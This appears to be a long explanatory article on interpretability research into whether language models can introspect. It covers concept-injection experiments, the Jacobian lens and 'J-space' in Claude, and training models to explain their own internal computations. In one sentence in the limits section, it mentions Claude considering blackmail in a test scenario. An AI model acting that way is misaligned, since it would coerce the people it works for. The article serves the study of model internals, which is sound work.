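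Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resemble the original more closely. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where the question about another model rarely produced a "yes", Qwen still reported its own injection more often than it made any of these false claims. So injection does bias Qwen towards "yes", and the bias depends heavily on wording, but at some layers it explains only part of Qwen's reports of injection.

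Macar and colleagues add an argument from geometry. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever the injected vector $v$ reaches far enough along a single direction $d$. Because it says "no" by default, the threshold $c$ is positive. If $v$ triggers a "yes", the opposite vector cannot:

$$d \cdot v > c > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \cdot (-v) < -c < 0$$

The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between their vectors, then the opposite of that difference. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of the pairs, which a single direction can't explain. But detection still depends substantially on one direction. When they replaced the part of an easily detected vector along that direction with the corresponding part of a rarely detected one, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing the rest of the vector instead reduced it to 44.4%.

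### The feed-forward route to "yes"

To find the components responsible, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of either the attention heads or the feed-forward network in one layer with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the attention heads in any single layer made little difference. Replacing the output of the feed-forward network in layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That network was also the only component whose output noticeably raised detection when the researchers copied it into a run without an injection.

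They then divided the feed-forward layers into features with transcoders, the tool that researchers had used to trace 36 + 59. Some features in the later layers, which they call gate features, push the answer towards "No". The most important one, in layer 45, is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as an injection gets stronger, whether the injection is a vector or its opposite.

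A single feature that reads the injected direction could not behave like this. As the strength $\alpha$ rises, its input either keeps rising or keeps falling, so its activity can't peak at zero. Two earlier features that each respond to one direction can produce the pattern if both suppress the gate. With made-up numbers:

$$e_1 = \max(0, \alpha), \qquad e_2 = \max(0, -\alpha), \qquad g = \max\big(0,\; 10 - 3e_1 - 3e_2\big)$$

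Without an injection, the gate's activity $g$ is 10. It falls to 4 at an injection strength of 2 in either direction, and to 0 at a strength of 4, so the gate no longer suppresses a "yes".

Macar and colleagues found features that act like $e_1$ and $e_2$ and called them evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and they are most common just after the injected layer. Some relate to the concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and changes of topic. When the researchers reset the carriers for the main gate feature to their normal values during an injection, the gate's activity roughly doubled.

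They also tested the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No". Resetting these to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the features for their push towards "No", and restoring that push was likely to produce more denials. Two other results are more informative. Copying the suppressed activity of the "No" features into runs without an injection made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting or copying the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" had almost no effect. Detection therefore seems to work mainly by switching off a default "No".

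The evidence that the carriers contribute to the answer is weaker. Resetting the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, perhaps because so many others carry the same information.

### Which position did the injection change?

An experimenter can avoid the problem of a general "yes" by asking the model where a concept was injected. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences and injected a concept into one of them. When the injection was at layer 2, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Its accuracy fell to chance for injections beyond about layer 8.

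In a version of the experiment with five sentences, the researchers injected a concept into one of them at layer 2 and recorded where each head's attention from the final token rose most. For all 32 heads in layer 3, it rose most at the injected sentence in every trial. The correct answer took many more layers to form. When the researchers used the logit lens to read an answer from the residual stream, it was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. They suggest that late injections fail because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer.

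The result for layer 3 is less surprising than it sounds, because adding a large vector to a sentence changes its keys, and therefore how strongly many heads attend to it. The researchers didn't block these heads or redirect their attention, so the measurement doesn't show that the model's answer depended on them.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, intervened on attention heads. They showed the model a list of ten labelled words and injected a concept into one word or none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written. They used three small models and averaged the results over six ways of labelling the words.

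| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With an injection** | | | |
| names the right position | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| answers "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| answers "none" after gate heads are reset | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| **Without an injection** | | | |
| names a position | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| names a position after gate heads are switched on | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

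All three models located injections far more often than the 10% expected from guessing among the positions. But the figures overstate how well they would do with an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model located best. The labels also mattered a lot. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13.3% of the trials without an injection.

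The researchers use the term "gate heads" for a set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of each model's heads. They searched for the 32 that together had the largest effect on whether the model named a position. They reset the heads by replacing their outputs during an injection with outputs from a normal run, and switched them on by putting outputs from an injection into a normal run. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects. The researchers searched separately for the heads to reset and the heads to switch on. The two sets share only 16 to 18 heads, so the gate heads are not one fixed group.

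A little later in the network, one or two "router heads" help determine which position the model names. Llama has one, head 24 in layer 17 (counting from zero), and Qwen and Gemma have two each. When there is an injection, these heads attend more to the token just after the changed word than to the word itself. An earlier head has presumably copied a trace of the injection forward one position, as in the "Tuesday to Thursday" example.

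Zou and colleagues tested the router heads by redirecting their attention. They injected a concept at one position and made the router heads put all their attention on the token after a different word. Qwen then named the other word's position, where nothing had been injected, in 63.2% of trials and the injected position in only 1.6%. For Llama, the figures were 70.0% and 3.9%. Gemma's answers moved less, with 36.0% for the other word's position and 27.6% for the injected one.

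A crossed patching test separates the contributions of the gate heads and the router heads. The researchers started with a run that had no injection. They replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, such as 3, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another, such as 7. If the gate heads supplied the location, the model should answer "3".

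| Position the model named | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the one from the router heads (7) | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| the one from the gate heads (3) | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| each other position, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

When a model named a position, the router heads mostly determined which one. But their location information alone was usually not enough to make Qwen name a position. When the router heads had their outputs from an injected run and the gate heads were reset, Qwen answered "none" in 76.3% of trials. The router heads also affected whether Qwen answered "none", since resetting only those heads during an injection raised the rate of that answer from 37.7% to 49.3%.

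The heads also help explain why models locate some concepts more easily than others. Concepts that a model locates well change the keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as concepts it tends to miss, but the gate heads' queries respond to that change 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. Whether a model reports an injection seems to depend more on how strongly its heads respond to the change than on the size of the change.

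### Do the attention and feed-forward findings conflict?

Macar and colleagues found that no attention head was critical and that a feed-forward layer mattered most. Zou and colleagues, however, found that small groups of heads controlled the answer. Both papers use the word "gate", but for components with opposite effects. An active gate feature blocks a report, whereas the gate heads' outputs from an injected run promote one.

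Much of the difference probably comes from where the experimenters put the vector. Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues built on, adds it at every position from the question onwards. The vector is therefore present at the position where the model produces its answer, and a feed-forward layer there can respond to it directly. Zou and colleagues changed one word earlier in the prompt. Attention heads have to bring that change to the answer position, so attention should matter more in their experiment.

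The two teams also looked for different kinds of effect. Macar and colleagues examined heads one at a time and replaced attention one layer at a time, while Zou and colleagues replaced 32 heads together, across four to eight layers. Self-repair may hide the effect of removing a few heads. Macar and colleagues say that attention layers contribute collectively and that the role of these layers remains unclear. Zou and colleagues didn't study feed-forward layers.

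The findings are compatible, but nobody has shown that they describe parts of one circuit. Repeating the feed-forward experiments on Gemma 3 27B with the vector added only to earlier positions could test this. If attention then became important while the feed-forward part of layer 45 still mattered, the heads would probably be delivering the signal that the gate features respond to.

### Detection without knowledge of the content

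When a model says "I detect an injected thought about bread", it claims that a thought was injected and that the thought is about bread. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these claims come from different processes. On their view, the model detects that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and it names the right concept only because the injected vector makes it likely to talk about bread.

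Their most striking evidence is that wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the detection process had access to the content, one would expect wrong guesses to be near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Three further experiments separate detection from naming:

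- The researchers replaced the model's preset "Ok" with the name of the concept. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, mainly for injections in the later half of the network.
- They counted how many words Qwen wrote before its guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Right ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 at layer 35, as if the vector needed time to overcome the default guess.

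Macar and colleagues also found evidence that detection and naming are separate. In Gemma, detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, and naming worked best for injections in later ones. Resetting the gate features cut detection to about a quarter. When the researchers had already written "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model, the same reset reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

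In the earlier cache experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often picked the injected concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reconcile this result with this view by suggesting that the vector's effects may have persisted without the model recognising them. This explanation seems right, but it also means that correctly naming the concept can hardly count as evidence of introspection in any experiment of this type.

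Models can detect some concepts more often than others even if detection is "content-agnostic". Gemma reported an injection of "trees" in 97% of trials and never reported one of "monuments". The content affects whether the signal arises, but Lederman and Mahowald dispute that the model can identify the content from the signal.

### Injections and unusual prompts

Singh and colleagues ask whether models detect that someone altered their activations, or only that their current state is unusual. In Lindsey's test, both are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that could detect only the unusual state would score just as well.

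They separated the two by adding a third condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This makes the model's state unusual without any injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of frequent detections and few false positives. But when the models had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", both often classified the obsessive prompts as injections.

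That choice may have been unfair because neither option described what had happened, so the researchers added a third answer for a manipulation of the text. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen leaned towards reporting nothing. Gemma 3 27B, which also largely reproduced the original effect, failed as well.

Zou and colleagues reply with two controls. In the first, they injected nothing and replaced one of the ten words with either a concept's name or a random word. The models picked out the changed position in only about 1% to 11% of trials, so they weren't just reporting odd words. But one odd word in a list is a much milder disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed with something, so this control doesn't show that the models could tell such an instruction from an injection.

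In the second control, they injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. The models located these less than 7% of the time, and named positions about as often as with no injection. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. However, the comparison is lopsided because they had selected the concepts, the layer and the strength for high accuracy, but had not selected the random vectors. A fairer control would also select the random vectors that a model locates best, then test them on new words. Opus 4.1 did report random vectors in 9 of 100 trials when Lindsey made them much stronger than his usual injections.

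In another experiment, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while a Claude model read a sentence. In separate trials, he asked the model which word it was thinking about or told it to copy the sentence. All the models tested did both tasks well above chance, so an injection doesn't simply make a model misread its text. This shows that the text and the planted concept can both remain available, but not that a model can identify where an unusual state came from.

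Zou and colleagues also question whether detecting an anomaly is an alternative to introspection. They would count the detection as introspective access if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it through an internal route. Under the stricter definition that Singh and colleagues use, neither that nor passing their three-way test would be enough.

Much of this dispute is about the word "introspection". When a model outputs "I detect an injected thought", the evidence supports a user reading this as "something about my current state is unusual", but not as the more specific claim that someone changed the activations.

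### The mechanism of a report and a report of mechanism

For 36 + 59, researchers traced how the model produced the answer "95" but not how it produced the explanation "carried the 1". In the injection studies, researchers traced the model's report about itself. When Llama-3.1-8B answers "5" in the ten-word test, Zou and colleagues can point to a head in layer 17 that helped select that answer. This is the closest research has come to connecting a model's statement about its internal state with particular attention heads and feed-forward layers.

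However, the researchers connected the report to the parts that produced it, and the model's output was only "5". A model can produce a true report by way of a gate feature without having any information about gate features. Similarly, a person with toothache can say which tooth hurts without being able to name the nerve that carries the signal, even though a dentist could trace it. "I detect a thought about bread" is a content self-account that doesn't refer to a head, a feed-forward layer or a cache entry.

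Some replies sound like descriptions of a mechanism. After an injection of "algorithms", Opus 4.1 said it was "as if certain neural pathways related to computational thinking were suddenly highlighted". Lindsey's experiment can confirm that the model detected the injection and named the concept, but not this further detail, which may be embellishment. The prompt had already mentioned the model's neural network and patterns in its neural activity, so the model could have taken the vocabulary from there.

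To test whether a model can report its own mechanism, an experimenter would have to change which component the model uses while keeping the planted concept and its position the same. This might be possible in Qwen3-4B, which has two router heads in layer 24. The experimenter could let only one head pass on the position, adjust its output so that the model still gives the same answer, and ask the model which head it had used. The model would first need to learn labels for the two heads. It would also need some way to tell their outputs apart, which would be impossible if both heads wrote the position to the residual stream in the same form.

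## Which internal states a model can put into words

In the injection experiments, a researcher planted the concept, but users more often ask about states the model produced itself, such as a planned rhyme or a subtotal in a sum. The July 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents a method for finding which of these states a model is ready to name. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

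### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, written as a column, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the logit lens from the earlier cache experiments gives the readout

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

It is less reliable in early layers, because later layers have yet to transform what they contain.

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) estimates that transformation. Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at position $t$. At the same position or a later one, $t'$, the final residual stream changes by about

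$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx M_{t,t'}\,\delta$$

The matrix $M_{t,t'}$, called the Jacobian, gives how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages of ordinary text and over all such pairs of positions. They then read the activation through this average and the unembedding:

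$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\big(M_{t,t'}\big), \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens again.

The averaging separates what a state generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one context. In a made-up example, slightly increasing the "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.6 on average. It also raises the score of "eight" by 2 when a passage asks about legs, but if only one passage in a hundred does, the average increase is 0.02. The lens therefore lists "spider" rather than "eight".

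Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this vector is the direction in which a small change raises the token's score fastest, averaged over contexts.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, compares the two lenses on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, and it was the top word from layer 22 to 24.

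Another method, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer to predict the model's output. It tends to show the final answer without the intermediate steps. On a question that Claude solved by first identifying Mars, the tuned lens gave the answer, "red", from the middle layers onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

### The J-space and its layers

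The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has numbers, so the J-lens vectors $v_w$ together could describe almost any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le 25$$

The J-space is the set of all vectors one can build this way. The sum closest to an activation is that activation's J-space component, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

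The limit of 25 comes from measuring when another vector improved the match no more than a random direction would, which typically happened at about that number. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained. *J-Space* cautions that this figure is a share of variance, not of the model's dimensions or information.

Twenty-five vectors also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because some of them stand for related words. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at once across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

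The lens's readout has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In later layers it is mostly the next word of the output, and in earlier layers it is mostly noise. The noise could mean that the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens fails there.

One measurement that doesn't use the lens supports the lower boundary. The researchers blended the embeddings of two country names and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

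### Reports follow a small part of the activity

In the simplest test of reporting, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's "Soccer" and "Rugby" coordinates and changed nothing else, Claude answered "Rugby".

The method partly guarantees that result, because it selects directions that affect what the model says. For a better test, the researchers took concept vectors that don't depend on the lens, made in the same way as those in Lindsey's injection experiments, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it for another concept's component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in 5% of trials, and in none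 when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

Claude can also bring a concept into the J-space on request. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, and "orange" appeared in the readout halfway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". Nothing about either task appeared in the copied sentence.

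Claude's control over which concepts are active in its internal states is imperfect. Mentioning a concept in the prompt activated it almost as often as telling Claude to focus on it. Telling Claude not to think about the concept didn't reduce its presence compared with a mention, but telling Claude that the concept was irrelevant to the task did.

The J-space can also differ from the rest of the network. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose in the J-space readout. A measure of the programming language based on activations outside the J-space hardly changed, although real Python code changed it a lot. If Claude said "I'm treating this as Python", the statement would be true of its J-space but not of most of its processing.

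### Intermediate results that the model never writes

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the readout, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer to "6". On 50 such two-step questions, replacing the unspoken middle step changed the answer to match in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

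Swaps of the middle step, "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, "8", by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model used the middle step to reach the answer, and that the "spider" swaps didn't work merely because the "spider" vector contained some of the answer.

The researchers also built representations of the middle steps without the lens. Swapping only their J-space components changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest, which contained most of the variance, changed it in 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

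Different operations can use the same vector. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of 48 with countries and none of the 48 with number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors may not match how it represents them.

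### What Claude does without the J-space

The researchers looked for tasks that don't depend on the J-space by giving Claude the same text with different instructions. For passages in Spanish, they swapped "Spanish" for "French", and for passages with lines of a fixed length, they swapped every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
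| name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| say whether the passage switches language | yes | yes |
| give the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| continue the text with line breaks | breaks at about the right width | no change |

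The results were similar across eight language passages and eleven line-length passages. The line-length results extend the earlier work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. Claude has to track a line's length to break it, but numbers appeared in the readout only when a question required them. Claude can therefore use information that doesn't become available for it to report until someone asks.

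The language results suggest that a model's account of itself can be right about an internal state but wrong about what that state caused. "Spanish" was in the J-space about equally often in every task, including the ones that didn't use it. If Claude said, "I noticed that the text was Spanish, so I continued in Spanish," the first half could be an accurate report of its J-space, but the swap shows that the word "Spanish" there did not determine the language it wrote in.

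In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text were essentially unaffected. Performance on translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. The drop on school maths problems was much smaller when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

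A lighter removal left Claude's descriptions of its own experience fluent but made them detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described a person waiting for bad news, so the effect isn't evidence that the original descriptions came from self-observation.

### The heads and feed-forward layers involved

The researchers passed single directions through the feed-forward layers and compared the size of the outputs to measure how these layers respond to the J-space. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions that individual neurons write produced outputs no larger than random ones did. Neurons' input weights matched J-space directions most in the early part of the 38–92 range, while their output weights matched them most in the later part. Feed-forward layers therefore seem to read from the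 J-space as soon as it forms and write to it more heavily towards the end.

Attention heads carry J-space content between positions. For each head, the researchers measured how strongly its output-value computation passed on J-lens vectors and whether each vector stayed recognisable. They called the top 1% of heads in the middle layers "broadcast heads". With these heads disabled, Claude reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce the rate. Disabling the broadcast heads changed the model's top choice for the next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

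J-space directions matched the heads' value and output weights far more strongly than other directions did. They matched the query and key weights less strongly, though still better than random directions did. A model may therefore be better able to name what a head carries than why the head attended where it did. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't ask Claude about its attention.

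The amplification in feed-forward layers may partly reflect how the lens chooses its vectors. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those along which a small change grows consistently as it passes through the network. AI consciousness researchers Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long make a similar point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. We should expect a method that selects directions for their effect on later words to find influential ones. The drop in reports after disabling the broadcast heads is harder to explain this way.

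Researchers can also use the lens to describe a component directly from its weights. One attention head's query weights matched British spellings such as "colour", and its value weights matched "Australian" and "Canadian". The head attends from a British spelling to a Commonwealth country mentioned nearby. The model can't read this from its own weights.

### Limits and a partial replication

The lens has a vector only for concepts that are a single token, so when Claude considered blackmail in a test scenario, the readout contained "black". The researchers built an extension from the average activations just before a given word. It recovered "blackmail", but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The lens also gives an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without showing how the model relates them. Because the Jacobian describes small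 changes averaged over many texts, it can miss effects specific to one prompt. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but not every test worked. Tests on translation and misspelled words succeeded, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The arithmetic and poetry tests failed, perhaps because of experimental errors or because Qwen is weaker than Claude. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. Until someone repeats that test with harder questions, the evidence that the middle step has its own role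 comes mainly from experiments on Claude.

Ostrow and colleagues report that the lens finds coherent features in open models better than standard alternatives do. They take no position on whether these features form a workspace.

### The comparison with a global workspace

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. It holds that most of the brain's processing happens in specialised, unconscious systems, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can use. The Anthropic researchers claim that something in Claude functions similarly, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

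The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but list differences between the brain and a transformer. The brain keeps a thought active through loops between regions, which a single pass through a transformer lacks. Human working memory holds three or four items rather than 25, although they think many of the 25 are aspects of one idea. They also wanted stronger evidence that concepts enter the J-space all-or-nothing. The researchers added the blended country names after an early draft of the commentary, and these provide some of that evidence.

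Butlin and colleagues separate three claims: that some representations are available for report and reasoning, that these representations form one connected stream, and that the stream coordinates specialised systems as the theory describes. They find strong evidence only for the first. The first claim is enough for judging a model's descriptions of itself, since a model could report a state accurately even if that state isn't part of a unified workspace.

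### Naming a result but not the steps

Dehaene and Naccache note that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often invent explanations for the rest. They suggest that the J-space has a similar limit, citing Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, but add that this "isn't yet sufficiently documented".

The best evidence in the Anthropic paper is another sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In Opus 4.5, the results appeared in the J-space in the order that the calculation requires: 21 at about layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 near the end. Changing each number by a method that didn't use the lens had its effect at matching depths. The researchers then swapped J-space contents in Sonnet 4.5:

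| Swap | Answer if the model uses the swapped item | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 133 | becomes the top answer |
| 42 → 63 | 70 | becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 70 | becomes the top answer |
| 7 → another number | depends on the number | more likely, but 49 stays first |
| 4 or 17 → another number | depends on the number | almost none |

The researchers conclude that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. If so, Claude may be able to report that it reached 21 but not how it added 4 and 17. If asked for its method, it would have to reconstruct one, probably the procedure taught in school.

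This is still an inference, for two reasons. First, the researchers did not ask Claude to explain the sum, so they tested which contents affect the answer but not which steps Claude can describe. Second, the missing effect for 4 and 17 could have other explanations. The swaps covered only the upper half of the network, and the addition could have begun lower down. The lens may also read small numbers poorly, as the failed swaps with number words suggest.

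The word "doubled" complicates the contrast between results and steps, because it names an operation that Claude used. "I got 21 and doubled it" could be an accurate description of Claude's own algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, the readout contained phrases such as "what does this mean". Pushing the activations away from these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. This preliminary finding suggests that some steps are in the J-space along with their results, though the push may have disrupted the model in other ways.

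## Training models to describe their own components

Claude's sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 suggests that a model may be able to name a result but not the steps behind it. Training might change this. Ordinary training never compares a model's explanation with its circuits, but in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison the training goal. They ran interpretability experiments on one model, the target, and used the results as correct answers to fine-tune a second model, the explainer. The explainer could start as a copy of the target or as a different model.

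There were three kinds of question. The first was what text activates a given direction in the target model's residual stream (an answer might be "city names"). The second was how patching the target's internal state would change its output. The third was how the target would answer if part of the prompt were missing.

Write $q$ for a question, $M$ for the target and $T(M, q)$ for the answer that the experiment gives. The explainer $\mathcal{E}$ learns by minimising

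$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}\big(T(M,q) \mid q\big)\big]$$

A question adds 0.69 to this average if the explainer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives it 0.9. The explainer therefore does well by agreeing with the experiment, even if its answer sounds implausible to a person.

### Replacing Paris with Rome

The patching questions resemble the earlier test with Paris and Rome. The target reads "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of permitted answers such as France, Spain and Italy, and answers "France". The patch comes from the same prompt about Rome. It is the residual stream at "Rome", averaged over one block of layers, $B$:

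$$v = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{\ell \in B} h_{\ell,\,\text{Rome}}$$

The researchers put $v$ at the position of "Paris" in every layer of the block. If the target then answers "Italy", the explainer should write that the most likely output would change to "Italy".

The explainer's question contains the Paris text, the patched token, the layers and the vector $v$. The researchers insert $v$ at the explainer's embedding layer, as if it were the embedding of a word. The question doesn't contain the word "Rome", so the explainer has to infer from $v$, or guess, what the patch contains.

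An exact match requires the explainer to predict correctly both whether the answer changes and what it will be. The table also includes the missing-text task, in which the target answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicted what the target would answer without the hint.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching, exact match | Removing a hint, exact match |
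|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the vector | 59.9% | not applicable |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and Qwen and Llama were each explained better by the model itself than by the other model. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 48.6% on patching and Qwen scored 41.7%.

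The explainer in the second row never received the vector, yet it scored only about four points lower and still beat the trained Llama that did receive it. The same was true with Llama as the target, where the explainer without the vector scored 45.2%. Most of the patching score therefore doesn't come from reading the internal state.

One likely source of correct responses is the prompt. The researchers aimed for an even split between patches that changed the target's answer and patches that didn't. When a patch doesn't change the answer, the correct response is the target's original answer, which a copy of the target can find by answering the question in the prompt.

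The patched position is another clue, because some patches fell on the list of permitted answers. In the training data for Llama, all 1,200 patches made in the upper half of the network on the new answer's own entry changed the output. Upper-half patches on unrelated entries did so only about a quarter of the time. A patch on the word "Italy" in the list is therefore a hint that the new answer is Italy.

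Self-explanation has its largest advantage, about 25 points, on the hint task, which involves no vector. A copy of Qwen can compute how it would answer the question without the hint, and Qwen would usually give the same answer. Training is useful here because untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so it would rarely have reported that a hint mattered. But the trained model is predicting behaviour and doesn't describe any component.

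### Describing what a feature responds to

Feature descriptions depend more directly on the vector, because the explainer receives no text from the target. Li and colleagues took features of Llama-3.1-8B from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the residual stream into many directions that are easier for people to label. They trained explainers on existing labels and tested them on features left out of training. A language model judged how well each description matched the label.

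They also tried whole residual-stream vectors, which have no labels. For these, another model predicted from the description which tokens would activate the vector, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the actual activations. Both scores are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Unseen features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
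| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The explainers learned more than a list of labels, since they beat the method that copies the label of the nearest known feature. When the researchers checked 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, they attributed only about 27 of the zeros to the explainer itself. In many of the other cases, the original label was poor.

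But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, explained Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, the version of it trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 as an explainer, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5. Explainers seem to do better when they represent things in nearly the same way as the target. Li and colleagues measured this similarity directly and found that explainers with activations closer to the target's generally gave better descriptions.

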